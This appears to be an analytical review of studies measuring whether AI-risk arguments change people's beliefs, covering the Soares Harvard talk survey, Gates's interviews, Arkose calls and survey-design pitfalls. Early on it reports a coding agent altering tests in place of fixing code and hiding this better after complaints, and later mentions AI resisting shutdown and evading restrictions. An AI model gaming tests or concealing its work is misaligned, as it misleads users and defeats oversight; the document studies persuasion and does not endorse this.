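According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), Soares began by imagining mad scientists who breed very intelligent "razor crabs" and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. People might laugh at first, he said, but "you should get concerned before the crabs start winning IMO gold medals". He then showed headlines about language models winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The crabs stood for systems that developers grow through training without knowing what goes on inside them.

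Most of the arguments that The Tech reports are about the alignment problem. Soares compared it to evolution, which gave humans a sex drive that led them to reproduce, but people can now use birth control to satisfy that drive without reproducing. Similarly, a coding agent told to fix failing code sometimes changes the tests instead. If the user complains, it apologises and sometimes does it again, but hides it better. In his most extreme example, an AI that has to keep a social network's users happy creates fake users, because they are easier to please, and eventually consumes the Sun for the energy to run more of them.

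Soares proposed stopping the development of superintelligence, meaning machines better than humans at every mental task, while keeping chatbots and self-driving cars. He thought this would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because the chips come from fragile supply chains. Survey respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which ruled out his proposal. Someone who expected governments to step in could answer 70% and still think that humanity would probably be fine. The answers are therefore likely to be higher than the same people's p(doom).

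### How far the answers moved

About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the survey before the talk and 113 answered it afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after responses of 89 people. Only 13 of the 89 were students, so the study provides very little evidence about how students respond.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
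| Midpoint of the median range | 50% | 70% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 chose the same range again. If the 35 who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this uneven would occur about once in 8,500 tries. The rise was therefore very unlikely to be random noise. Noise was a real possibility in the AI Impacts polls, where 20% went up and 15% went down.

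The median rose about three times as much as the mean. This is because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only stay where it was or jump to another range. The median of 89 answers is the 45th from the lowest. Suppose 46 people start in the range around 50% or below, and the other 43 start higher. If two people then move from the range around 50% to the one around 70%, the 45th answer will be in the range around 70%. The median rises by 20 points, although the other 87 people haven't changed their answers and the mean has risen by less than half a point.

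The median answer at Harvard rose from 50% to 70% and the mean rose by 6.4 points, but the typical attendee didn't change their answer. The rise came from a third of the group, who became more worried and raised their answers by at least 20 points on average, so the talk affected more than a couple of people.

The mean is also slightly artificial because it treats everyone in a range as being at its midpoint. A change from 58% to 62% could count as a 20-point rise, and a change from 42% to 58% might count as no change. These errors may partly cancel out. Asking each person for an exact number would have avoided the problem.

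Half of the audience is missing from these figures, including anyone who left early, was too annoyed to fill in the second survey, or forgot to. If none of the missing people changed their minds, the average rise across the room was about 3.2 points. If some of them became less worried, it was lower.

The matched group was also unusually worried before the talk. At least half of them chose the range around 50% or a higher one. The Americans in the AI Impacts polls gave a mean answer of 24% and a median of 11% to a similar question, and in the poll Jain reports from a few months after the talk, 27% of voters called human extinction from AI likely. These comparisons are rough because the Harvard question assumed unimpeded development and also covered severe disempowerment. But the gap is unsurprising, because the event's advertising gave people who found the book's argument absurd little reason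 to come. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* included the book's subtitle, "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", and said that the race to build superhuman AI had put humanity on the path to extinction.

As with the applicants to AI safety courses, this could have made the audience either easier or harder to persuade. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the global-priority statement, which left almost no room for an increase. The rise to 96% amounts to two or three people, although Kestin and Soares found a statistically significant increase on the full five-point scale, presumably because some people went from agreeing to agreeing strongly.

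More generally, how worried the public appears depends heavily on the question asked. In late September 2026, after a summer of news about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a 2% risk, so this doesn't mean that the public is now as worried as the Harvard audience was. It does suggest that the same talk might draw a different audience now.

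There was no control group, so it's impossible to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the setting. The attendees spent an hour in a hall full of worried people, with a confident speaker, and then answered a survey run by that speaker. Kestin and Soares warn about self-selection and social pressure, and also that nobody knows whether the result would hold for other speakers, formats or audiences.

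### Did newcomers move more?

The most interesting result concerns how much people already knew. Kestin and Soares asked attendees how familiar they had been with the topic. Among those who said "a little", the average estimate rose by 12 points. The rise was 10 points in the next most familiar group and 3 points in the one after that. Among the 10 self-described experts, the average fell by 4 points. (One person had known nothing at all, which is too few to analyse.)

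The shares of people who went up or down follow the same pattern. Of those with a little familiarity, 60% went up and nobody went down. Among the experts, nobody went up and 20% went down. Across all 89 people, the correlation between familiarity and the size of the shift was −0.38. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.55, so there is probably a real link, though it could be weak.

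Kestin and Soares conclude that an event like this can shift people's views, "particularly among newcomers to the topic". This is plausible because newcomers hear several of Soares's points for the first time, while someone who has read about AI risk for years has already considered most of them. Gates also noticed in the interviews with machine-learning researchers that people who hadn't thought about AGI before seemed more likely to revise their estimates.

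The evidence is weakest for the experts. Two of the 10 experts (20 per cent) account for the whole decline, and they dropped by an average of 20 points. If experts who change their minds are equally likely to go up or down, two of them would both go down a quarter of the time, so this result is no reason to think that the arguments backfire with experts.

It's more informative that none of the 10 experts went up. Among the other 79 people, 37% did, and if experts had the same chance, there would be only about a 1% chance of none going up. So the experts were probably harder to persuade than everyone else. This may be weak evidence about experts in general, because these experts were self-described, and an expert who goes to a book talk on extinction probably already has a firm opinion about it.

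The pattern doesn't depend on the experts, though, because the average rise also shrinks from 12 to 10 to 3 points across the other groups. A bigger problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when the talk could have affected the answer. Two attendees might each have read the same three magazine articles about AI risk. One was struck by the story of the coding agent, raised her estimate, and realised how little she had known, so she ticked "a little". The other thought he had heard most of it before, left his estimate unchanged, and gave himself a higher familiarity rating than she did. With enough pairs like this, newcomers would appear easier to persuade in the survey even if everyone had started with the same knowledge.

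Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse this problem. Asking first avoids it, but the question may change how people respond to what follows. An attendee who has just called herself an expert may feel that an expert shouldn't be swayed by a book talk. One design they consider randomly assigns people to get the question before or after. At Harvard, that would have left about 45 people with matched answers in each half, enough for only a very rough check on whether the pattern depended on when the question was asked.

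There are other explanations too. Newcomers may be more sensitive to social pressure because they know less about the subject. People who have discussed AI risk for years may have a standard answer, such as "about 30%", that they keep giving even when their thinking shifts a little. Because the ranges are narrower near the ends of the scale, people with extreme views can also move up or down a range without adding much to their group's average.

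Carelessness is a less likely explanation. If newcomers with no real opinion had given a different answer each time, some of their answers would have gone down, and none did. A ceiling on the experts' answers is unlikely to explain much either, because the more familiar attendees were less concerned than the others and had room to rise.

It seems more likely than not that newcomers really were easier to persuade. The study is much weaker evidence about how large the difference was or whether the content of the arguments caused it.

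### Becoming more confident

Attendees' self-rated confidence in their estimates also rose. People whose estimates of the risk went up more tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares think this suggests that people were really updating their beliefs.

That could be right. Someone might arrive with a vague sense that AI could be dangerous and leave able to explain why a system can do well in training without doing what anyone wanted. She would then have a better basis for estimating the risk. If she also found the argument sound, her estimate and her confidence should both rise.

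But people can also become more confident because they have heard mostly one side. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996), some people read the arguments for one side of a legal dispute and others read the arguments for both. Those who read one side predicted how many of those who read both would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had read both.

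People often don't notice that they are missing relevant information. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024), Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher found that participants given only part of the relevant information thought they had about as much as they needed, and felt just as competent to decide as those given all of it. Which part they received strongly influenced their decisions.

The Harvard event was less one-sided because it included counterarguments, but the arrangement still favoured Soares, who spoke first and could answer each objection. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (2002) reports four experiments in which people heard two sides of a dispute. A weak case for the second side often made people more confident in the first, especially if the first case had been strong. A listener may similarly assume that the objections to Soares were the best available and conclude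 that he is probably right. That inference is sensible only if a committed critic couldn't have made better ones.

In the first AI Impacts poll, by contrast, nobody answered the counterarguments, and estimates mostly fell. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but both suggest that which side speaks last affects people's estimates.

Confidence rose most among the less familiar attendees, which fits both explanations, because they had the most to learn but also knew the fewest objections beyond those raised on stage. The link between confidence and estimates may also exist because some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. If such a person forms an opinion and moves to 70%, their confidence will rise with their estimate, whether the opinion comes from careful reasoning or a memorable story.

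Kestin and Soares could have used the survey to ask attendees for the best objection to Soares's argument. This would have helped distinguish understanding from one-sided exposure, because it would be a sign of understanding if those who gained the most confidence could also state a good objection. They could also have sent the second survey to a random half of the audience straight after the 13-minute talk and to the rest at the end. If the counterarguments made people reconsider, those surveyed at the end should have been less confident than those surveyed earlier.

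## How long changes last and whether people act on them

Kestin and Soares gave out their second survey right after the Harvard event, so nobody knows whether the 29 people who raised their estimates still held the new ones a week later. The reading experiments and polls have the same limitation, since they measured beliefs within minutes. The main evidence on what happens later among AI researchers comes from Vael Gates, who wrote to most of the 97 interviewees again.

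### Gates's interviewees five months later

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers. (The other 11 had already agreed to let Gates publish anonymous transcripts, which was the main reason for writing.) The email asked for that permission and put two more yes-or-no questions:

- "Did the interview have a lasting effect on your beliefs?"
- "Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work?"

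Of the 86, 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) had taken new action at work.

Because 82 of the 97 researchers answered, the missing answers hardly change the result. If the interview had no lasting effect on any of the other 15, who didn't answer or didn't get the email, the share who were lastingly affected falls to 43%. If it had a lasting effect on all 15, the share rises to 59%.

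The wording of the first question is a bigger problem, because a "lasting effect" could be in either direction. A researcher who came away finding the case for AI risk weaker than she had assumed could truthfully answer yes. About 60% of those who had never called the alignment argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. That gap could easily be chance, and it didn't appear for the instrumental incentives argument. But these figures do show that many of the 42 had not agreed with Gates about alignment.

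*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, by Gates, tested what predicted which researchers would be affected. Their views on when AGI would arrive and their opinions of the two arguments did not predict this. Newcomers to AI safety may have been affected more, but Gates found it hard to tell. The only good predictor was whether people had said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something (a correlation of 0.49 among the 50 people who answered both questions).

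Gates concluded that asking people whether they have changed their mind is a useful test during a conversation. It may be, but the answers in the conversation and the later email were both self-reports to the same friendly interviewer, and someone who likes to be encouraging will probably say yes both times. The two answers also did not always match. Of the 19 people who had said they had not changed their minds and later answered the email, 7 reported a lasting effect. Perhaps the arguments took a few weeks to have an effect, or perhaps they counted having something new to think about as an effect on their beliefs.

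Of the 13 interviewees who had said they were potentially interested in alignment research, 11 answered the email, and none reported doing anything new. All 12 people who did report new action had either said no to alignment work or given no answer about it. Of the 28 who had said no and later answered the email, 7 had taken new action. If the 11 interested people had been just as likely to act, there would be only about a 4% chance of none of them doing so. The team compared so many variables that a result like this was likely to turn up somewhere, so it's poor evidence that interest discourages action. It does suggest that people's stated plans at the end of a pleasant call are a bad guide to what they will do.

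Gates also couldn't identify most of the new actions. Starting a project on alignment would count, and mentioning the subject to a colleague might too.

### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, when it was closing for lack of money. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of people had only one. Arkose introduced catastrophic risks from AI, then discussed research, jobs and funding that might suit the person.

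Arkose reports that 78% of these professionals said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% gave feedback, so the share of everyone who had a call depends on what the other 48% would have said:

lowest possible share = 0.52 × 0.78 ≈ 41%

highest possible share = 41% + 48% = 89%

Because of the missing answers, the true figure could lie anywhere in a range of 48 percentage points, three times as wide as the range in Gates's follow-up. Both extremes are unlikely, since they require every nonrespondent to have given the same answer. The true figure is probably below 78%, because someone who thought the call was a waste of time has little reason to spend more time on a form about it. If half of the nonrespondents would have reported an acceleration, the overall share would be 65%.

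People filled in this form straight after the call, predicting how much it would change their involvement. Most of the predicted changes were small. In Arkose's breakdown of the first 86 answers, 61.6% of people expected an acceleration of up to three months, 13.9% expected three to twelve months, and 3.5% (three people) reported a significant change of trajectory. The number of people reporting such a change was still three when Arkose had 115 answers. The 78% would include both someone who applied for a grant three weeks earlier than planned and someone who changed career.

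An acceleration doesn't require a change of belief either. A researcher who was already worried about AI could leave the call with the same opinions but knowing which funder to contact. Beliefs probably changed most among the many newcomers. Arkose found most of its participants by emailing people whose work leading AI conferences had accepted, and judged that 46% of this group had known nothing about AI safety before the call. The overall 78% covers both this group and people who came through AI safety programmes and wanted career advice.

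Arkose also sent a short form six months after each call, asking what people had done. In a funding proposal written after 223 calls, it reported 12 responses. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Five is 42% of the responses but about 2% of the calls. The 2% figure is too low, since some calls were probably too recent for a six-month form, and the 42% figure is probably too high, because people with news to report are more likely to reply.

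These results come from a very unusual group, the 2.3% of professionals who responded to Arkose's emails. Arkose emailed between 200 and 500 people a week. The response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after Gates handed over to a new director, Victoria Brook. Arkose suspected this was because it had already written to the most promising people. It also noted that Brook worked on British time, so researchers in the United States could only book calls in the morning.

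The change of director provided a small test of whether the results depended on Gates. Of the 38 people who gave feedback after talking to Brook, 76% reported an acceleration, compared with 79% for Gates. With so few people, a real difference of 10 points could have gone undetected, but Gates's personal charm is unlikely to explain most of the positive feedback.

### How persuasion fades on other subjects

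Neither follow-up had a control group. Better-controlled experiments on other subjects give some idea of how quickly the effect of an argument fades.

For *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) ran two randomised experiments with opinion pieces on subjects such as a flat tax, Wall Street and the American rail company Amtrak. One had 3,571 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and the other had 2,181 from what the researchers called an elite sample (both numbers are as corrected in the paper's *Errata*). An opinion piece moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, on average, compared with the control group.

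The World Economic Forum (2018) reports that in follow-up surveys, the gap between readers and the control group had closed by about half after 10 days and hardly changed between day 10 and day 30. About half of the effect therefore remained on day 30, whereas only an eighth would have remained if it had kept halving every 10 days. Some of the effect faded quickly, and the rest seems to have been fairly stable, at least for a month.

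If the effects of AI risk arguments fade in the same way, the 1.3-point rise in the AI Impacts polls would shrink to less than a point within two weeks. The 6.4-point rise at Harvard would shrink to about 3 points, even if the arguments had caused all of it. This is a rough guide, since an opinion about Amtrak is very different from a probability of human extinction. But any demand effect should also weaken after the study ends, which is another reason to expect smaller changes later.

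An effect that fades by half takes four times as many people to detect. Field's experiment with machine-learning researchers would have needed about 140 people per group to detect a shift of a quarter of a step on a five-point scale. Detecting half that shift 10 days later would require about 560 people per group to answer the later survey. In the elite sample, 1,358 of the 2,181 participants (62%) answered again after 10 days. At that rate, an experiment on AI risk would have to start with about 900 researchers per group.

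Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found a longer-lasting effect with a method closer to Gates's interviews. They recruited people who believed in a conspiracy theory and had them rate their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against their particular version of it. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, which would lower a rating of 80 to 64. The effect was still there two months later and also occurred among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

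The main analysis covers 2,044 people in two studies, but only the first study, which had 748 participants, included follow-ups after 10 days and two months.

The journal Science, which published the paper, issued a formal warning to readers about it, summarised in Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They told Science that the corrected results had the same direction, significance and approximate size, and Science said it was evaluating them. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published a corrected dataset. The two-month result is promising but provisional until other researchers have checked that dataset.

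Even if the finding holds up, it may not carry over to AI risk. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked can learn many new facts from a model, and those facts will be the same in two months. The case for AI risk is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so someone who finds it persuasive may later hear an equally persuasive reply, with no settled facts to help them choose. However, the researchers in Gates's interviews heard responses to their own objections, which may make a change of mind last longer than one produced by the same essay given to everyone.

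### Whether students who studied meat ethics bought less meat

Someone can believe an argument for years without acting on it. To find out whether people act on what they learn, researchers need a record of behaviour that doesn't rely on self-reports. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) used records from campus restaurants at a university in California for *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*

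They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Both groups read a philosophy article, could watch a related video and then had a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant. The control group is close to the comparison class that the LessWrong critics wanted from Anders.

In a later questionnaire properly completed by 1,032 students, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts for 495 of the students from before and after the classes, and looked at purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal.

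| | Meat ethics group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that factory-farmed meat is unethical, after the class | 43% | 29% |
| Meals that contained meat, before the class | 52% | 52% |
| Meals that contained meat, after the class | 45% | 52% |

The fall of 7 percentage points is probably too large to come only from students who changed their opinion. The class seems to have persuaded an extra 14% of students that factory-farmed meat is unethical. If nobody else had changed what they ate, each of those students would have had to cut meat from 52% of meals to about 2% to lower the group's average by 7 points. Few people give up meat that completely after one class. This calculation is rough, because the students with receipts may have differed from those who answered the questionnaire. But it's more likely that some students ate a little less meat without changing their answer, so a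 survey can miss people whom an argument has influenced.

As a second test of behaviour, the researchers gave students food vouchers, but few students used them, and the results showed no detectable effect. It is also unclear whether the article, the video or the discussion made the difference, and the receipts don't show what the students were eating a year later.

Concern about AI risk is harder to act on than doubts about eating meat. A student with doubts about meat can choose a meatless lunch for the same price any day, but a student worried about AI has no similar daily choice. She might change her degree or career, which is a lot to expect from a single class, or sign a petition, which takes a minute and is weak evidence of concern. A class on AI risk could therefore change students' minds and still lead to almost no visible action.

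University records show whether students later enrol in another course on AI safety. For researchers, publications are the closest thing to proof of action, since anyone can check whether a person has begun to publish on alignment, even if that person never answers emails. Experimenters could also offer participants a small bonus and let them give some of it to an AI safety charity. Based on the charitable-giving class, a suitable control group would be students who had studied global poverty and were offered the same choice.

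### When AI changes between the two surveys

Beliefs about AI change even without a class or an interview, while beliefs about meat probably change little over a term unless someone teaches a class on it. Between Gates's interviews and the follow-up email, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and a Google engineer made headlines by claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. A researcher whose opinions had shifted by July might have credited the interview with a change that mostly came from the news. But if the interview was the reason she paid attention to the news, she might have been right to credit it.

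Asking how many years away AGI is creates a further problem, because the answer changes as time passes. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) describes researchers' combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence as about eight years shorter than in 2016, down from 45 years away to 37. But six of those years had passed between the surveys, and the predicted date had moved only from 2061 to 2059. A follow-up survey should therefore ask for a calendar year. Otherwise, someone who has predicted 2061 all along will seem to have changed her mind.

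A control group deals with both problems if the researchers also survey it again. In a hypothetical example, two randomly assigned groups estimate the risk three times, and only one of them reads an AI risk argument.

| | Before | Straight after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the argument | 10% | 16% | 18% |
| Control group | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Difference | 0 points | 4 points | 2 points |

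The argument's effect, measured against the control group, halved from 4 points to 2. Readers did not seem to forget what they had learned, since their average gain grew from 6 points to 8. The control group's average rose more over the same period, perhaps because its members heard similar arguments elsewhere. If readers were forgetting the argument, an organiser could send them a reminder. But if everyone else is catching up, the course mainly brought forward a change that would have happened anyway, which is also how most of Arkose's participants described their calls.

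The difference could also grow. A student who learns in March why an AI system might resist being switched off may think little of it until September, when she reads about an AI agent that got round its restrictions. She recognises the pattern, and her estimate of the risk rises more than that of a friend who never took the class. A survey on the last day of the course would be too early to detect this effect. Researchers who ran a later survey without a control group would attribute the rise to either the course or the news, although it depended on both.

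Arkose could have run such a study at little cost by using a lottery to make half of the people who accepted its invitation wait six months for their call. With 311 people, the study could have detected a rise from 5% to about 14% in the share doing some work on AI safety. The main drawback is that the wait is longer than the time most people expected a call to save them.

With a third group, a study could measure what the conversation itself adds. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes newer experiments with 1,514 American adults who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. One group discussed their theory with a chatbot, another read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information, and the control group chatted about whether cats or dogs make better companions. In a study of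 AI risk, the first group could have a call like Gates's, the second could read the same arguments, and the third could talk to the same interviewer about their own research. If the first group was still more worried than both other groups after six months, the call would have had an effect that reading the arguments or getting friendly attention did not.

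## How far reported changes of belief can be trusted

Much of the evidence from courses, calls and interviews is people's own reports that they changed their minds. 70% of the graduates of ML Safety Scholars said that AI safety now seemed more important to them, and 78% of those who gave Arkose feedback said a call had accelerated their involvement. Before-and-after surveys avoid some of the problems with such reports but have others. Some of these problems make the arguments look more persuasive than they are, while others hide real changes in belief.

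### Answering a different question

In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether the allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent answered "more likely". The allegations cannot have made many of them like him more. According to Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, they were probably trying to say that they supported him anyway. This is called response substitution, where people who are asked how their view has changed instead state what their view is.

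To test this explanation, Graham and Coppock asked a random subset of people to state their current view before saying whether a piece of information had changed it. These people were 10 percentage points less likely to report any change, presumably because they had already expressed their view.

Graham and Coppock then compared people's reports with the results of randomised experiments. One experiment concerned a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota who denied a colleague's accusation of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. But when only some people read about the accusation, it lowered Republicans' support by 2 points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect on Democrats, who presumably hadn't wanted to vote for him anyway.

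They tested ten pieces of information on supporters of both parties, which gave 20 comparisons. In 12 of the 20, people's reports pointed in the opposite direction to the experiment. Tossing a coin would have got about 10 wrong. Some of the true effects were close to zero, so the direction of the experimental result was itself partly luck, but this can't explain the biggest errors. After reading a list of provisions in the 2017 tax cuts, 70% of Republicans said it had made them more supportive, although the experiment detected no effect. According to the corrected table in the paper's *Errata*, the figure was only 30% among Republicans who had first stated their view of the law. (These were small groups, of 37 and 47 people.)

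Response substitution can exaggerate the effect of AI risk arguments in either direction, depending on the audience. Most students in ML Safety Scholars had already encountered the subject, and some may have ticked "more important" to say that they found it important. Students in a sceptical class might say that a lecture made them less worried when they only meant that extinction was science fiction. The lecture would then seem to have backfired even if nobody had changed their mind.

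The simplest remedy is to ask the same question before and after exposure to the arguments. Lumley (2022), a statistician, calls this a much better way to detect changes than asking people whether their opinion has changed, but notes that researchers may have to keep using a question after they have thought of a better one. A course organiser who improves the wording halfway through the term can't tell whether a change in the answers comes from the teaching or the new wording.

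People who took a course years ago can no longer be surveyed before it. For such cases, Graham and Coppock recommend the counterfactual format. An organiser would ask former students how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and then how they would have answered if they had never taken the course. This format gave the wrong direction in only three of the 20 comparisons. It still understated the damage to the Minnesota legislator among Republicans by about half, and it measures people's beliefs about a course's effect, and those beliefs may be wrong. But it would be an easy improvement to any alumni survey.

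### What Wilson's readers reported

*Effective AI Outreach*, by Noah Wilson, describes a pilot study of 100 people in the United States, 20 of them friends and family and the rest recruited through Prolific. Each person read one of four short texts about AI risk. One text compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell the honest applicants from the flatterers and schemers. People spent about three minutes on the whole survey, and 52% of those who read this text said it had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

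The 52% figure represents 13 of 25 people, and it is the same for all four texts combined. Of the 100 readers, 79% reported at least a slight increase. Wilson concluded that concern about AI risk is "highly tractable", meaning easy to influence.

The answer options make this conclusion hard to support. Readers could say they were less concerned, unchanged, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned. If people had picked one of the five at random, 60% would have reported an increase and 40% would have said "moderately" or "much". Readers reported more concern than that, so they weren't clicking at random. But offering three options for "more" and one for "less" also suggests to readers that an increase is the normal answer.

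Nobody knows how concerned the readers were before they read the text. A reader who had already worried about AI for years could choose "much more concerned" to show how strongly they felt, and Wilson would count them among the people the text had influenced most.

A before-and-after question would probably have shown a much smaller effect. In the main AI Impacts poll, which used shorter texts, 20% of people raised their estimate of the risk and 15% lowered it. At those rates, 5 of Wilson's 25 readers would have raised their estimate and about 4 would have lowered it. The passage about the eight-year-old may be more persuasive than a few sentences about black boxes, and people can become more concerned without changing their probability. Randomised experiments have also found that articles and headlines raise perceived risk, so the reading probably had some effect. But it is very unlikely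 that three minutes of reading really made four in five people more concerned.

A test about COVID gives a rough idea of how much the question format could affect reported changes. In SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of people asked directly said they had become more concerned about COVID after a new variant appeared, compared with 17% in the counterfactual format. If the same ratio applied to Wilson's study, the 79% would fall to about 34%.

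The question may also explain why appeals to experts did well in Wilson's study. Of the 25 people who read about experts' concerns, 20 said they had become more concerned and none said they had become less concerned. In the AI Impacts polls, a text about expert opinion raised estimates less than any other text did. When Wilson's readers said they were more concerned, some may have meant that they took the experts seriously, and their estimates could have stayed the same or even fallen. But the two texts also differed, and Wilson's named famous people who had called for a pause in AI development.

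### When the meaning of the answer changes

Surveying people before and after a course accurately measures changes in their beliefs only if they understand the question and the scale the same way both times. If the course changes that understanding, the resulting error is called response-shift bias.

A survey can show no change even when a student's concern has risen. Suppose a student rates her concern about catastrophic risks from AI at 4 out of 5 in the first week, when the worst dangers she has heard of are deepfakes and job losses. By the last week she has learned about the argument that AI could cause human extinction and is far more worried, but her standard for extreme concern has risen too, so she chooses 4 again.

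The error can also go the other way. Another student gives a 30% chance of "catastrophe", which he takes to include mass unemployment. During the course he learns that the lecturer uses the word to mean extinction, and in the last week he answers 5%. The survey shows a fall of 25 points, although he may think unemployment and extinction are each as likely as before.

One remedy is to ask people at the end to rate, given what they know now, how concerned they were at the start. The first student might say that she now sees her original concern as a 2. Both ratings are then on the same scale, and the organiser needs only one survey. This is especially useful for questions about understanding, since a beginner rating her knowledge of AI safety doesn't yet know how much there is to learn.

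The objection to this method is that people misremember. Longitudinal studies cited by Graham and Coppock found that people tend to remember their old attitudes as closer to their current ones than they were, which would make a change look smaller. But people also tend to exaggerate how much their own personalities have improved, and a student who has spent ten weeks of evenings on a course may similarly want to believe that she has made a lot of progress. It is therefore hard to predict the direction of the error. The student who says "2" may be remembering her old concern correctly, or she may be exaggerating how much the course changed her.

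It is usually better to measure beliefs about AI risk in the first week, with a question that leaves less room for reinterpretation. "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" has a definite outcome, a date and a scale on which 10% means the same thing in both surveys. A rating of concern from 1 to 5 has none of these. Organisers who want to use such a rating could collect it at the start and again at the end, when they could also ask people to recall where they started. They could also ask in the first week which dangers people had in mind, which would help to show whether people's understanding of the question had changed.

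Asking where someone began also differs from the counterfactual format. Suppose a student starts a course in spring at 5%, and the news would have brought her to 12% by summer even without the course. If she is at 15% by summer, an accurate answer to "Where did you begin?" implies a rise of 10 points, while an accurate answer to "Where would you be without the course?" implies a rise of 3.

### Telling researchers what they hope to hear

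In most studies of AI risk arguments, demand effects would make the arguments look more persuasive, because the people running the study usually hope to raise concern.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested how large demand effects are online. They repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people, and told some participants what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from different outlets. Some first read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets that favoured their own party, and others read the reverse prediction. Neither statement made people more likely to behave as predicted.

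Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants an extra 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, this increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about attacking a foreign country and by about 5 points in one about welfare. Participants from a different survey company didn't respond even to the money. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses a less reassuring explanation for the results, which is that many participants hadn't taken in what they read. In Mummolo and Peterson's own checks, many people couldn't pick out the hypothesis a few minutes after reading it, which supports this explanation.

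Other studies have also mostly found small demand effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* also found that revealing the hypothesis made no difference, and its participants came from Prolific, where Wilson and Georgiadis recruited theirs. So demand effects are probably not the main problem with Wilson's 80 paid readers, though the 20 friends and family may have been more eager to help. But *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* found, across 52 studies, that telling people the hypothesis moved their answers towards it by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The results varied so much that in some settings their answers might move away from it.

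Small demand effects still matter here because the changes in belief are also small. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, 2018) deliberately put pressure on participants in 11 classic tasks and estimated that demand could shift answers by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. If people's estimates of AI risk vary as much as those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, 0.13 standard deviations is about 3 percentage points, and the meta-analysis figure is about 5. The average rise was 1.3 points in the AI Impacts polls and 6.4 at the Harvard book talk.

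The reassuring online results probably don't apply when the teacher or speaker is in the room. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give in person, which online surveys remove. Someone who has spent an hour listening to Soares has been paying attention and knows what he thinks. A student may also report agreement because she likes her lecturer or worries about her grade.

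There is some evidence against a large demand effect in person. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* found that people responded very little to strong pressure, both in a laboratory and online. Adair, Sharpe and Huynh (1989) reviewed 86 studies of educational experiments and found no sign that special attention, or knowing they were in an experiment, changed students' results. But neither study had people tell a lecturer whether they now agreed with the lecture. Demand is therefore likely to be a bigger problem in Anders's classes, Gates's interviews and the Harvard hall than in a Prolific survey, but nobody has measured how much bigger.

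Good design can reduce the pressure on students to give the answers they think the survey team wants. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that it is normally enough. In a class, someone other than the lecturer can run the survey, keep the answers anonymous and include questions about other dangers. An organiser who is still worried can measure the effect of this pressure directly. Half of the students, chosen at random, would read that the survey team expects the course to make people more worried, and the rest would read that it expects the reverse. Each expectation should be one that someone on the team actually holds. If the two halves end up at 16% and 15%, pressure to please can't explain a rise of 6 points.

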